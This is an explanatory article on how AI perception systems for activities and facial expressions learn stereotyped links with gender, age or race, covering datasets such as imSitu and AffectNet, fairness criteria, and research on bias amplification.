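# Stereotyped links between activities or emotions and gender, age or race in AI systems that perceive people

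## What do these systems do, and what is a stereotyped association?

Human-centred perception systems are AI models that infer what people in images or video are doing, expressing or feeling. Developers build them for driver-drowsiness detection, assistive robots, health care, safety monitoring and the assessment of wellbeing. The models learn from large collections of labelled or captioned pictures, and these collections contain patterns in who does what. In some of the best-known collections, most of the people cooking are women and most of the angry faces are men's. A model that picks up such a pattern has learned a stereotyped association, which is a link between an activity or emotion and a demographic group that matches a social stereotype.

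### Three kinds of system

Activity recognition systems identify what is happening in a photograph. The simplest ones return a single verb. Situation recognition systems also return the people and things involved and the role each one plays. Much of the research on gender and activities uses imSitu, a dataset of about 125,000 images and 504 verbs. Each verb has its own list of roles, taken from a lexicon called FrameNet. The roles for cooking are agent, food, container, heat source, tool and place, according to *Augmenting Visual Question Answering with Semantic Frame Information* (2020). *Commonly Uncommon* (2016) explains each role as a question, so the agent role of "carrying" becomes "who is doing the carrying?". The model answers each question with a noun. For the agent, that noun is often "man" or "woman", so the model has to give a gender as part of its answer.

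The model studied in *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) scores every verb against the image, scores every pairing of a role and a noun under that verb, and returns the combination with the highest overall score. "Woman as agent" has a separate score under each verb, so the model can learn that the pairing is common for cooking and rare for coaching. Newer systems mostly change how the image is represented. ClipSitu, which *Dynamic Scene Understanding from Vision-Language Representations* (2025) treats as the state of the art of its time, starts from the image features of a vision-language model but still fills in a verb and its roles.

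A facial expression recognition system takes a picture of one face and returns one label from a short list. The usual list has the six emotions that the psychologist Paul Ekman proposed as basic (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise), often with "neutral" as a seventh label. Some systems instead return two numbers, one for valence (how pleasant the emotion is) and one for arousal (how excited it is). The output doesn't include gender, so a researcher testing whether a model labels men "angry" more readily needs another source for which faces are men's.

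Vision-language models relate images to text. One of the two main designs takes an image and an instruction and writes free text. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) instructed one such model, LLaVA, to describe the activity or emotion of the person in a picture in at most 50 to 60 words. The model doesn't have to choose its answer from a fixed list, so it can mention that the person is young or a woman even if the instruction doesn't ask for age or gender.

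Other vision-language models, of which CLIP is the best known, only score how well an image matches a sentence. One network turns the image into a long list of numbers, a second turns the sentence into a list of the same length, and the score measures how nearly the two lists point in the same direction. Anyone can use such a model as a classifier by writing candidate sentences ("a photo of a person cooking", "a photo of a person driving") and taking the one with the highest score. The candidates can be any sentences, including ones about a person's character or profession, so a wider range of stereotypes can show up.

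### Where an association can sit

Dogan and colleagues use the term "associational bias" for activities or emotion labels that become disproportionately linked with particular groups, even when nobody has specified a demographic attribute. The standard example of an activity is cooking. Women are doing the cooking in most of the cooking images in the imSitu dataset, and Zhao and colleagues found that a model trained on these images linked cooking to women even more strongly than the images did. An example for emotion is the label "angry" in AffectNet, one of the largest collections of labelled faces. In *Less can be more*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2024) found that women's faces make up about half of AffectNet's training set but 28% of the faces labelled "angry".

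That 28% describes the training data, and anyone can find it by counting before a model exists. An association can also appear in a model's outputs. Finding it there means running the trained model on new images and counting how often it identifies the agent of "cooking" as a woman, or how often it describes a cheerful person as "she". Finally, an association can appear in the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that a network computes on the way from input to answer. For example, the numbers for "cooking" might lie closer to those for pictures of women than to those for pictures of men, even when the pictures are otherwise alike.

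Data shape a model's representations, and representations shape its outputs, but finding an association in one of the three is only partial evidence about the others. A model could give balanced answers on one task while its representations remain skewed, and the skew could reappear when a developer reuses those representations for another task. This is a practical concern with CLIP because many systems use its image features. If most of the people cooking in the test pictures are women, even a model that makes no mistakes will link women with cooking, so raw counts of outputs have to be compared with some reference. The formal measures differ mainly in which reference they use.

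### Perceived gender

All of this counting depends on knowing who is a man and who is a woman, but the datasets rarely include people's own reports of their gender. Researchers instead use perceived gender, a judgement from appearance, usually with two categories.

Sometimes annotators judge a person's gender. Zhao and colleagues say in a footnote that they consider only a gender binary "as perceived by annotators". For imSitu, they could take gender from the agent role. Their second dataset, MS-COCO, labels objects but doesn't distinguish men from women, so they used each picture's five captions. If any caption contained "man" or "woman", they marked the picture accordingly, and they discarded pictures whose captions mentioned both. The rule is sensible, but it excludes a man and a woman cooking together, as well as anyone whom all five caption writers called a "person" or a "chef".

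In other studies, a classifier makes the judgement. AffectNet has no demographic labels for its subjects, so Dominguez-Catena and colleagues used a second model, FairFace, to label each face as male or female. They cite an accuracy between 92% and 98% for FairFace, but acknowledge that its predictions may not match people's self-reported gender, particularly for gender-nonconforming people. They defend using it because they study trends across populations, not individuals.

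That defence works as long as the errors fall roughly evenly across expressions, and they might not. If the classifier tended to label smiling faces "female", it would create part of the link between women and happiness that it was supposed to measure. Errors like this could plausibly explain a small skew, but it is hard to believe they explain the result for angry faces. To turn an even split into 28% women, the classifier would have to mistake more than two in five angry women for men.

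The same problem is worse for age and race. *Person Perception Biases Exposed* (Jacques Junior, Palmero and colleagues, 2020) studies how annotators judge personality from short videos. It notes that there is no gold standard for "ethnicity" categories and that nobody can say how many gender categories there should be. The study estimated apparent age with a model whose error averaged about seven years.

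Perceived gender is arguably the right variable for testing whether a system links anger to people who look like men, because stereotypes operate on appearance. The annotator, the model and the later user all respond to how someone looks. It is unsuitable for studying how a system treats non-binary people, whom a two-value scheme cannot represent, or trans people whom the annotator or classifier has misread. Most of the evidence on stereotyped associations doesn't answer those questions.

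### What an expression label records

There is a similar gap between an emotion label and what the person felt. A face in a dataset is labeled "angry" because someone looked at the picture and chose that word, or because a search engine returned the picture for a query about anger. In most datasets, nobody asked the person in the picture what they were feeling.

How much this matters depends on how closely faces follow feelings, which psychologists dispute. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), the most influential sceptical treatment, reviews the evidence for what it calls the common view, on which a scowl signals anger, a smile happiness, and so on. People do make the expected face more often than chance would predict, but in a meta-analysis of 76 studies cited in the review, it appeared in only about 22% of emotional episodes on average, with individual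 emotions ranging from 11% to 35%. Expressions are also not specific to one emotion, since people scowl when they concentrate or are confused. Barrett and colleagues conclude that commercial "emotion detection" detects facial movements rather than emotions. They advise readers of emotion research to replace "accuracy" with "agreement", because a typical test measures whether viewers choose the same word.

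Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, reported similar numbers. The average co-occurrence was .13 for the full predicted expression and .23 with partial expressions included, and the strength of the emotion correlated .30 with the strength of the expression. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably co-occur with their predicted faces. A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), draws the opposite conclusion from the same analyses. It points out that the association is up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and argues that some of the exclusions in the meta-analysis made it look smaller than it is.

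The two camps are largely answering different questions. A correlation of .30 is respectable evidence that faces and feelings are connected, but it also means that the intensity of the expression accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the intensity of the feeling, which is very little to go on when judging a stranger from one photograph. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* fits this reading. It analyzes recordings of people in North America, Europe and Japan reacting to 2,185 evocative videos. The average reaction to a video predicted the average feeling it produced, but individuals varied a great deal, and a recognition system normally has to judge individuals.

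Few datasets label the same faces both for what the person felt and for what the face showed. *Smile on the Face, Sadness in the Eyes* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that does. The researchers showed emotional film clips to 121 participants, who then rated their own feelings. The recorded faces were labelled separately by an automatic model and four experts. "Neutral" was much more common among the face labels than among the self-ratings, so much of what participants reported feeling did not show on their faces, at least as the labellers saw them. The comparison probably understates the difference, because the researchers kept the automatic label wherever it agreed with the self-rating and sent only the disagreements to the experts.

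A model that saw only the faces matched 47% of the expression labels and 30% of the self-ratings. Most of that gap comes from the abundance of "neutral", which is an easy default guess. When each of the seven labels counts equally, the scores are 27% and 26%, so the results don't clearly show that faces reveal expressions better than feelings.

Research on speech shows the same split between speakers and observers. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) compared speakers' ratings of their own emotion with observers' ratings, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For spontaneous monologues that speakers rated straight afterwards, agreement was about .30 on how positive the emotion was and roughly zero on how activated the speaker felt. For acted conversations that speakers rated after watching the recording, agreement was .78 and .56,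 respectively. Acting probably explains some of the difference, but watching the recording also puts speakers in the position of an observer.

Observers may misread some groups more than others, or in a different direction, which complicates the study of stereotypes. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) reports a small test of this, using written text rather than faces. People described an event that had made them feel a given emotion, the researchers removed the emotion word, and annotators tried to identify the emotion. The annotators were wrong 27.8% of the time for men and 23.6% for women. With faces, if annotators see anger more readily in men, their labels will reflect that, and a model that matches those labels perfectly will get a perfect score despite having learned the annotators' stereotype. Without self-reports, nobody can distinguish this from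 a real difference in how often the men in the pictures were angry.

### Why these tasks invite stereotypes

Much of the trouble is that the right label is often unclear. When *Chehre* (2026) had 1,242 participants choose labels for videos of facial expressions, their agreement on the best label was 0.305, where 0 is chance and 1 is unanimity, even though they were a fairly uniform group of mostly young people at one university. Activities are more concrete, but *Grounded Situation Recognition* (2020) notes that labelling the roles often means supplying objects that are hidden or outside the frame. Context helps in such cases. *Context Reconsidered* describes how a close-up of Serena Williams's face takes on a different emotional meaning once viewers see that she has just beaten her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. Similarly, a model that can barely make out an object in a cook's hand can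 improve its accuracy by guessing that it is a spatula. But the person's appearance is context too, and the model can also improve its accuracy by guessing that the cook is a woman. How much this helps depends on the pictures, which come largely from the web. AffectNet's creators searched for particular emotions and did not balance the results by gender, whereas laboratory collections typically record every emotion from every subject, which keeps any group from being overrepresented in one emotion compared with the others.

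## How does an association differ from unequal accuracy?

A model trained on skewed pictures can be less accurate for one group than for another. It can also attach a label such as "angry" to one group more often than to another. These are separate faults, and a test for one can miss the other. Researchers in algorithmic fairness have developed formal criteria for both, mostly with loans, hiring and criminal justice in mind, but the criteria apply to faces and activities with little change.

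### The criteria

Let $A$ be a person's group, $Y$ the true label of the picture and $\hat{Y}$ the label the model gives. For a face, the "true" label is usually an annotator's judgement.

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires the model to give each label $y$ at the same rate in every group:

$$P(\hat{Y}=y \mid A=\text{woman}) = P(\hat{Y}=y \mid A=\text{man})$$

This formula doesn't include the true label, so under parity a model that labels 30% of women "angry" must also label 30% of men "angry", whatever their faces show. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gives an equivalent reading, in which you learn nothing about someone's group from the label they received.

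Equalised odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, compares only people who have the same true label $y$. For every label $\hat{y}$ the model could give them, it requires

$$P(\hat{Y}=\hat{y} \mid Y=y, A=\text{woman}) = P(\hat{Y}=\hat{y} \mid Y=y, A=\text{man})$$

The model has to recognise anger in the same share of angry women as angry men, so that recall is equal. Among people who aren't angry, it has to wrongly label women and men as angry equally often. It can label a larger share of men as angry overall only if a larger share of the men are angry.

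The accuracy gap is simply the difference in how often the model is right:

$$P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid A=\text{woman}) - P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid A=\text{man})$$

*A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) lists equal accuracy, statistical parity and equalised odds as separate criteria. A researcher can also compute the accuracy gap for a single label, as a difference in recall.

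Cramér's V measures the strength of an association. It starts from a table that counts how many people in each group $g$ have each label $y$. If group and label were unrelated, the expected count in a cell would be $n_g n_y / n$, where $n_g$ is the size of the group, $n_y$ the number of people with the label and $n$ the total. The chi-squared statistic adds up the squared departures from these expected counts, and V rescales the sum to lie between 0 and 1:

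$$\chi^2 = \sum_{g,y} \frac{(n_{gy} - n_g n_y/n)^2}{n_g n_y/n}, \qquad V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2/n}{\min(|G|-1,\ |Y|-1)}}$$

Here $|G|$ is the number of groups and $|Y|$ is the number of labels. With two genders, the denominator is 1. V is then 0 if every label has the same mix of women and men, and 1 if each label occurs with only one gender.

The table can hold a dataset's labels or a model's outputs. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues report a V of 0.19 for the labels in AffectNet's training set. Nearly nine-tenths of the chi-squared statistic comes from the labels "angry", which has a shortage of women, and "happy", which is 60% female. The other five labels are all between 44% and 49% female. V summarises the table in one number, so a researcher has to look at the counts to see which labels account for the association.

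### Four hundred faces

Suppose a test set has 200 women and 200 men, and every face is either happy or angry.

In case A, half of each gender is angry. The model correctly labels 95 of the 100 happy women but only 75 of the 100 angry women. For men, it correctly labels 75 of the 100 happy faces and 95 of the 100 angry ones. In case B, the faces are the same, but the model correctly labels 95 of each emotion for women and 75 of each for men. In case C, the model makes no mistakes, but 40% of the women and 60% of the men in the sample are actually angry.

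| Women / men | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly angry | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 40% / 60% |
| Recall for "happy" | 95% / 75% | 95% / 75% | 100% / 100% |
| Recall for "angry" | 75% / 95% | 95% / 75% | 100% / 100% |
| Overall accuracy | 85% / 85% | 95% / 75% | 100% / 100% |
| Labelled angry by the model | 40% / 60% | 50% / 50% | 40% / 60% |
| Cramér's V of the outputs | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
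| Statistical parity | fails | holds | fails |
| Equalised odds | fails | fails | holds |

In case A, the model labelled 80 of the 200 women (40%) as angry, of whom 75 were angry and 5 were happy. It labelled 120 of the 200 men as angry, of whom 95 were angry and 25 were happy. The expected count in every cell of the output table is 100, and each actual count differs from it by 20, so $\chi^2 = 4 \times 20^2/100 = 16$ and $V = \sqrt{16/400} = 0.20$.

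Neither fault implies the other. The model in case B is much less accurate for men, but it doesn't link anger to either gender. The model in case A links anger to men. It tends to miss anger in women and to see anger in men who are happy. But it makes as many mistakes about women as about men, so an audit that compared only overall accuracy would pass it.

Recall for each label exposes this. Let $d_h$ be women's recall minus men's for "happy", and $d_a$ the same difference for "angry". When half of each gender is angry, as in cases A and B, a little algebra gives

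$$\text{accuracy gap} = \frac{d_a + d_h}{2}, \qquad \text{gap in "angry" labels} = \frac{d_a - d_h}{2}$$

In case A the recall differences are −20 and +20 points, so they cancel in the accuracy gap but add up in the gap between how often the system assigns each label to the two groups. In case B both differences are +20 points, so they add up in the accuracy gap and cancel in the label gap. In this simple setting, unequal accuracy is the sum of the two recall differences, and association is the difference between them. A study that reports recall by label and by group is therefore much more useful than one that reports a single accuracy figure for each group.

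In both case A and case C, the model labels 80 women and 120 men angry, so V is 0.20 in both. Any other measure calculated only from groups and outputs would also be the same for both cases. A researcher therefore needs the true labels to distinguish a learned stereotype from a true difference in the sample.

Even comparing predictions with true labels doesn't show why a model errs. Hardt and colleagues call a test "oblivious" if it uses only the joint statistics of true labels, predictions and groups, and they prove that such tests can't distinguish some situations that intuitively differ in fairness. The model in case A might treat long hair as evidence against anger, or it might mistake heavy eyebrows for a frown. Both would produce the same table but need different repairs. A gender cue in the data also need not lead to unequal performance, as Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) state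 in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, which catalogues such cues.

### Why one model can rarely satisfy both criteria

Statistical parity and equalised odds conflict whenever the groups have different base rates, meaning different true frequencies of a label. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, derive this in a few lines. Let $p$ be the share of a group that is truly angry, $T$ the model's recall for "angry" and $F$ the share of non-angry people it wrongly labels angry. The share of the group it labels angry is then

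$$q = pT + (1-p)F$$

Under equalised odds, $T$ and $F$ are the same for both groups. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's leaves

$$q_m - q_w = (p_m - p_w)(T - F)$$

Parity requires the left side to be zero, so either the base rates are equal or $T = F$. If $T = F$, the model labels angry and non-angry people "angry" at the same rate and is no better than guessing.

In the same equation, $T - F$ can't be larger than 1, so a model with the same error rates for men and women can't widen the difference between them. If a model exaggerates a stereotype, so that its outputs differ more by gender than the true labels of the test pictures do, its error rates must also differ by gender.

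Bargh and colleagues illustrate the conflict with an invented bank that preselects mortgage applicants. One third of experienced workers repay on time and 10% of young workers do. A classifier that meets both criteria selects 30% of everyone, whether or not they would repay. A better one selects 70% of those who would repay and 30% of those who wouldn't, in both groups, but it then selects 43% of experienced workers and 34% of young workers. To select 30% of each group while still selecting 70% of those who would repay, the bank has to select 10% of the experienced workers who wouldn't repay and about 26% of the young workers who wouldn't.

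### Measuring associations without true labels

True labels are often missing. Open Images, a large public image collection, has nearly 20,000 possible labels, and nobody has checked every label against every picture. *Visual Identification of Problematic Bias in Large Label Spaces* (2022) gives the example of a photograph of a car with no "butterfly" label. Any criterion that depends on true labels has to count the butterfly as absent, even though nobody may have checked for one.

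Aka, Burke and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth*, avoid the problem by counting only what the model outputs. Their measure comes from linguistics, where researchers used it to find words that keep company with each other. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two labels occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(x,y) = \ln \frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

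PMI is zero when two labels occur together as often as chance predicts, positive when they do so more often, and negative when they do so less often. In case A, women labelled angry are 20% of all faces, compared with the 25% expected by chance, so the PMI of "woman" and "angry" is $\ln 0.8$, or about −0.22. For "man" and "angry" it is $\ln 1.2$, or about 0.18.

To get a measure of gender skew, Aka and colleagues subtract one group's PMI from the other's. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

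$$\ln P(y \mid x_1) - \ln P(y \mid x_2)$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two groups. In case A this is $\ln(0.4/0.6)$, or about −0.4. Case C gives exactly the same value, because PMI also looks only at outputs.

In their experiment, the system predicted even the labels "man" and "woman", so the method is easy to run on any image tagger. But, as with FairFace, mistakes about gender can create part of the link that the method measures.

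### The boundary is not sharp

The gap in statistical parity for a label is $P(y \mid x_1) - P(y \mid x_2)$. The PMI gap uses the ratio of the same two rates instead of their difference. Statistical parity computed label by label is therefore also a measure of association, and Aka and colleagues list it as one. V is closely related, since it is zero exactly when parity holds for every label. The main distinction is whether a measure uses true labels, as recall, accuracy and equalised odds do, or doesn't, as with parity, V on outputs and PMI.

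The findings can change a great deal depending on whether the two groups' rates are subtracted or divided. Suppose a label appears on 4 in 1,000 pictures of women and 1 in 1,000 pictures of men. The parity gap is a negligible 0.3 percentage points, but the PMI gap is $\ln 4$, or about 1.4, far larger than in case A. In Open Images, the 100 labels with the largest parity gaps each occurred at least 6,104 times, while the 100 with the largest PMI gaps included labels that occurred as few as 15 times. The labels most skewed towards women included "Happiness" and "Smile" by the parity measure, and "Mascara" and "Treggings" by PMI.

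When counts are small, a single picture can change the ratio, so Aka and colleagues prefer a normalised version of PMI, which picks up both common and rare labels. One common form divides PMI by $-\ln P(x,y)$. *Assessing Demographic Bias Transfer from Dataset to Model* (2022) applies normalised PMI to facial expression datasets, where both emotions and groups tend to be unevenly represented.

The names of the measures can also mislead. Dogan and colleagues say that measures such as equalised odds don't directly capture associational bias, and in one case in their experiments the association with women grew while the accuracy gap shrank. But they call that accuracy gap "demographic parity", which normally refers to how often a label is assigned, not how often it is assigned correctly.

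*Biased Heritage* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues, 2025) uses "demographic parity" in another sense. Its formula converts the model's answers to percentages for each group and each true emotion before adding them up. This removes the base rates, as if every emotion were equally common in every group. Applied to the 400 faces, the formula gives 0.40 for case A and zero for cases B and C. Unlike V and ordinary parity, it identifies the one model that has learned to link anger with men, but it requires true labels.

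In practice the measures often rise together. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues trained models on 66 deliberately skewed versions of AffectNet, and all seven of their fairness measures correlated with the V of the training data (rank correlations of 0.53 to 0.70). They suggest that the mathematical conflicts matter mainly when a developer optimises a model for one criterion, and less when someone audits a model that nobody has tried to correct.

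Showing that an association is a stereotype takes evidence about what people believe, which none of these measures provides. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, asked 80 people about the 80 object types in the MS-COCO dataset. Only 13 types, including handbags and trucks, had a gender stereotype according to more than half of the people asked about them. Nobody saw one in 18 others, including keyboards, which earlier research had cited as an example of a stereotyped association with men.

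### When the groups really do differ

In case C, the model labels more men as angry because more of the men are angry. People disagree about whether that is a fault, and they can't settle it with arithmetic.

Hardt and colleagues write that a perfect predictor "can hardly be considered discriminatory", and they object to statistical parity because it rules out such a predictor whenever base rates differ. In case C, any model that labelled the same share of women and men angry would misread at least 40 of the 400 faces. Parity doesn't guarantee good treatment either, since the model in case B satisfies it but misreads a quarter of the men.

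Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue more broadly against treating every group difference as bias. They give the example of a language model that generated the false statement that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 used equal treatment of groups as the standard.

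The opposing view starts from doubts about the labels. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends statistical parity when flawed or biased measurement makes the true label untrustworthy, but warns that parity misleads when base rates really differ. Bargh and colleagues similarly distinguish a record of who repaid a loan, which is a fact, from a record of whom a company hired, which may contain the prejudices of those who did the hiring. Expression labels are closer to the hiring record, since they can carry the annotators' stereotypes. If half of each gender in case C was actually angry, but annotators overlooked the anger in 20 women and saw anger in 20 happy men, a model that copied their labels would satisfy equalised odds, and only its failure to meet parity would indicate a problem.

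A difference can also be real in the sample and absent elsewhere. Women's share of the "angry" faces in AffectNet, for example, shouldn't be taken as an estimate of their share of anger in the world. A model that has learned to associate anger more with men will still do so where men and women are angry equally often, and there it will behave like the model in case A. To check for this, researchers can test the model on pictures with equal base rates. If the link disappears, the model was responding to expressions, and if it remains, the model has learned something about gender. However, this test doesn't correct for biased annotators, and balancing the pictures means discarding some of them. AffectNet's test set has only 3,488 faces, and Dominguez-Catena and colleagues left it unbalanced partly because balancing would have made it even smaller.

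People can also use accurate labels to target a group. Dwork and colleagues reject parity as a general definition of fairness, but they describe what can happen without it. If most of a group has low credit scores, a hostile lender can show low scorers an offensive advertisement instead of the ordinary one, driving away most of that group while keeping most other customers. This can happen even when the scores are accurate. Anyone who wanted to single out men could use an accurate anger detector in the same way.

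For a system that labels expressions, the objection about labels seems the strongest of these, because it casts doubt on whether the difference is true. If the labels are reliable and the test resembles the conditions where the system is used, it is hard to call case C a fault in the model, though using the model may still be objectionable. Labels for activities tend to be more reliable than labels for emotions, since it is usually easier to establish whether someone is cooking than whether they are angry.

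Equalised odds doesn't apply when a model is asked to draw "a person cooking", because there is no true gender for it to get right. Whoever measures the association has to choose whether to compare it with the training data, the population or an even split. Wang and colleagues distinguish descriptive tests, which are about the world as it is, from normative tests, which are about how it should be. The drawing request doesn't specify which kind of test it is. Neither do many benchmarks, which only compare, for example, the jobs a model gives to men and to women when it completes a sentence.

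## Do models exaggerate the links between activities and gender?

As in the cooking example, a model sometimes links an activity to a gender more strongly than its training pictures did. Researchers call this bias amplification, and they measure it against the training data rather than the population or an even split. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) explains that a model that gives a label to women and men at unequal rates amplifies bias only if those rates differ from the ones in its training data. A model can therefore reproduce a strong stereotype from its training data without amplifying it.

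### The 2017 experiment

Zhao and colleagues introduced the idea in 2017. They kept the imSitu verbs that normally have a human agent, which left 212 verbs and about 60,000 images, and used their situation recognition model. For each verb they calculated a bias score:

$$b(\text{verb}, \text{man}) = \frac{c(\text{verb}, \text{man})}{c(\text{verb}, \text{man}) + c(\text{verb}, \text{woman})}$$

Here $c$ is the number of images with that verb and that agent. The score for men is 0 if every agent is a woman, 0.5 if the genders are even and 1 if every agent is a man. The score for women is 1 minus the score for men. They calculated the scores once from the training labels and once from the model's predictions on new images. They didn't need true labels for the new images because they assumed those images had the same mix of people and activities as the training set.

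In the training set, 67% of the people shown cooking were women and 33% were men. In the predictions, the shares were 84% and 16%. The paper's abstract gives the figures for cooking as "over 33%" and 68%, which are the differences between women's and men's shares in percentage points.

To summarise all the verbs, Zhao and colleagues took the gender $g_v$ that was in the majority for each verb $v$ in training, and averaged how much its share grew:

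$$\text{mean bias amplification} = \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{v} \left[ b_{\text{predicted}}(v, g_v) - b_{\text{training}}(v, g_v) \right]$$

Cooking contributes 0.17 to this sum. The average over all verbs was 0.050, or five percentage points, and 0.042 on a second set of new images. Fewer than half of the verbs (45.75%) showed any amplification, so some of the increases were large. The share of "serving" agents who were men fell from 40% to 12%, while the agents of "tuning", already 88% male, became entirely male.

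In the training data, one gender made up at least 70% of the agents for 46.95% of the verbs. These verbs showed more amplification, 0.072 on average.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with 66 types of object in MS-COCO. Men were in the majority for 86.6% of them, though knives, forks and spoons appeared more often with women. The mean amplification was 0.040 on the test images, and men's share rose by more than 0.10 for keyboards and computer mice.

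### Why a model that maximises accuracy amplifies

Models exaggerate these links in large part because guessing the more common answer improves accuracy. Zhao and colleagues note that a classifier trained only for accuracy on lopsided data can learn to give the majority label every time. A model that can get some information from the picture won't always do this, but it will give the majority label when the picture is ambiguous.

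Suppose there are 200 pictures of people cooking, 134 of women and 66 of men. In half of them the person is clearly visible, and the model gets the gender right. The other half show little more than hands and a pan. Those 100 pictures are of 67 women and 33 men, but the model can't tell which are which. If it labels them all "woman", it is right 67 times. If it labels a random 67% of them "woman" and the rest "man", it is right only about 56 times ($0.67 \times 67 + 0.33 \times 33$). Labeling them all "woman" is therefore more accurate, but the model then labels only 33 of the 200 cooks (16.5%) as men, half the true number.

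That is almost exactly the observed 16%, but only because half of the pictures in the example are unclear. Such a large share is plausible for the 2017 model, which got both the verb and the noun for a role right only about 24% of the time.

A picture can give weak or strong evidence of a person's gender. If there are two women for every man among the cooks, "man" is the better answer only when the evidence in the picture favours a man by more than two to one. For a verb with an even split, a faint cue is enough to decide the answer either way, and there is little skew to amplify. This fits the finding that more skewed verbs showed more amplification.

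If this were the whole explanation, amplification would disappear once the model reported probabilities instead of a single answer. In the example, the model would give each unclear picture a 33% chance of showing a man, and the expected number of men would return to 66. Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*, checked this with the same kind of model on imSitu. Amplification was 0.097 in the model's top answers and 0.032 in its probabilities. When they adjusted the probabilities to remove their amplification, 0.067 remained in the top answers. Having to choose one answer seems to account for about two-thirds of the effect. Jia and colleagues conjectured that overfitting causes much of the rest, because the model's probabilities became more extreme as it overfitted.

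### Two errors behind one number

In the example with 200 pictures, the model recognised cooking every time and misread only gender. A different model could produce the same result by reading everyone's gender correctly but making mistakes about cooking. Suppose it misses the cooking in 34 of the 66 pictures of men and labels 34 women who are washing up as "cooking". Its outputs would then show 32 men and 168 women cooking, so men are again 16%. The 2017 score uses only a model's outputs on new images, so it can't distinguish the two models, even though the first needs to get better at recognising gender and the second at recognising cooking.

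Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, made this their main criticism and proposed measuring the two errors separately. With $A$ for gender and $Y$ for the activity, as before, and hats for the model's predictions, they calculate two differences for each gender $a$ and activity $y$:

$$\text{gender to activity:} \quad P(\hat{Y}=y \mid A=a) - P(Y=y \mid A=a)$$

$$\text{activity to gender:} \quad P(\hat{A}=a \mid Y=y) - P(A=a \mid Y=y)$$

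Each difference starts from the true gender or activity in a picture and compares the model's prediction of the other with the truth. If a gender and an activity occur together less often than chance would predict, the difference changes sign, so a positive number always means a stronger link. The final measure is the average over all pairs, calculated separately for each direction. The model that misreads gender has amplification only from activity to gender, and the model that misreads cooking has it only from gender to activity.

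Wang and Russakovsky applied this to the predictions that Zhao and colleagues had released for MS-COCO. Men made up 70% of the people with keyboards in the training data and 83% in the predictions. The model predicted "man" for 78% of the pictures that contained a keyboard, which is too often. But it found keyboards in only 0.20% of the pictures of men, when the true figure was 0.32%. The exaggerated link came from the model using keyboards to predict gender, and a better keyboard detector would not have removed it.

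The 2017 score also uses an even split between men and women as its dividing line, which can misclassify objects when a dataset has more of one gender. In MS-COCO, men are 71% of the people pictured overall but only 56% of those pictured with ovens. Ovens are therefore relatively female, but the score classes them as male because more than half of the people pictured with them are men. The model exaggerated the real link by finding too few men near ovens, and the score counted this as a *reduction* in bias of 0.10. The same problem affects the finding that 86.6% of the objects lean male, because much of that lean reflects the larger number of men in the dataset.

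The model's general tendency to answer "man" also affects the average. It answered "man" for 75.6% of the pictures, when the true share was 71.2%. Wang and Russakovsky raised the threshold for answering "man" until the totals matched, and the mean amplification for MS-COCO fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Most of the original figure therefore came from this tendency, which raised the amplification score for every object classed as male. It can't explain the cooking result, where the model exaggerated the share of women in a dataset that has more men.

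Wang and Russakovsky also covered the people in the pictures, trained models on the covered pictures and measured amplification again. With the people hidden, a model has less information about gender and more reason to infer it from the surroundings. Amplification from object to gender rose from 0.027 to 0.049, as expected, while amplification from gender to object fell slightly, from 0.001 to −0.005. The 2017 score nearly doubled, which gives the misleading impression that hiding people's gender made the whole system more biased.

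A developer can eliminate amplification from activity to gender by not having the system predict gender, and Wang and Russakovsky argue that few applications need it to. Such a system can still amplify from gender to activity, for example by being more likely to predict "cooking" when the person looks like a woman.

They also found that models with the same design and nearly the same accuracy can differ considerably in amplification because of random variation in training, so small differences should be interpreted with some caution. In a survey of recent fairness papers, Wang and Russakovsky found that 25 of 48 reported a fairness measure without error bars.

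### Newer measures and newer models

Average amplification can be close to zero even when a model exaggerates some links and weakens others, because the increases and decreases cancel out. In *Men Also Do Laundry*, Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2022) found a good deal of this cancelling in models trained on a version of imSitu in which they had balanced gender for each verb and for indoor and outdoor scenes. Amplification towards gender averaged 0.7 percentage points when they kept the plus and minus signs, and 11.9 points when they ignored them.

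They also looked at combinations of labels. In imSitu, "unloading" and indoor scenes each lean male, but unloading indoors leans female, because the women mostly unload laundry or dishes while the men unload packages outdoors. Scoring one label at a time misses this. On the balanced imSitu data, an undirected version of their measure was 9.4 points across all labels and combinations, and 18.0 points across combinations alone.

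Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, point out that ignoring the signs produces a number that can't show a model *weakening* a link, because any change makes it larger. Random error also makes it larger, especially for combinations that occur in only a few test pictures. The 11.9 points therefore show that the model departed from its training data in both directions, but not that it strengthened stereotypes overall.

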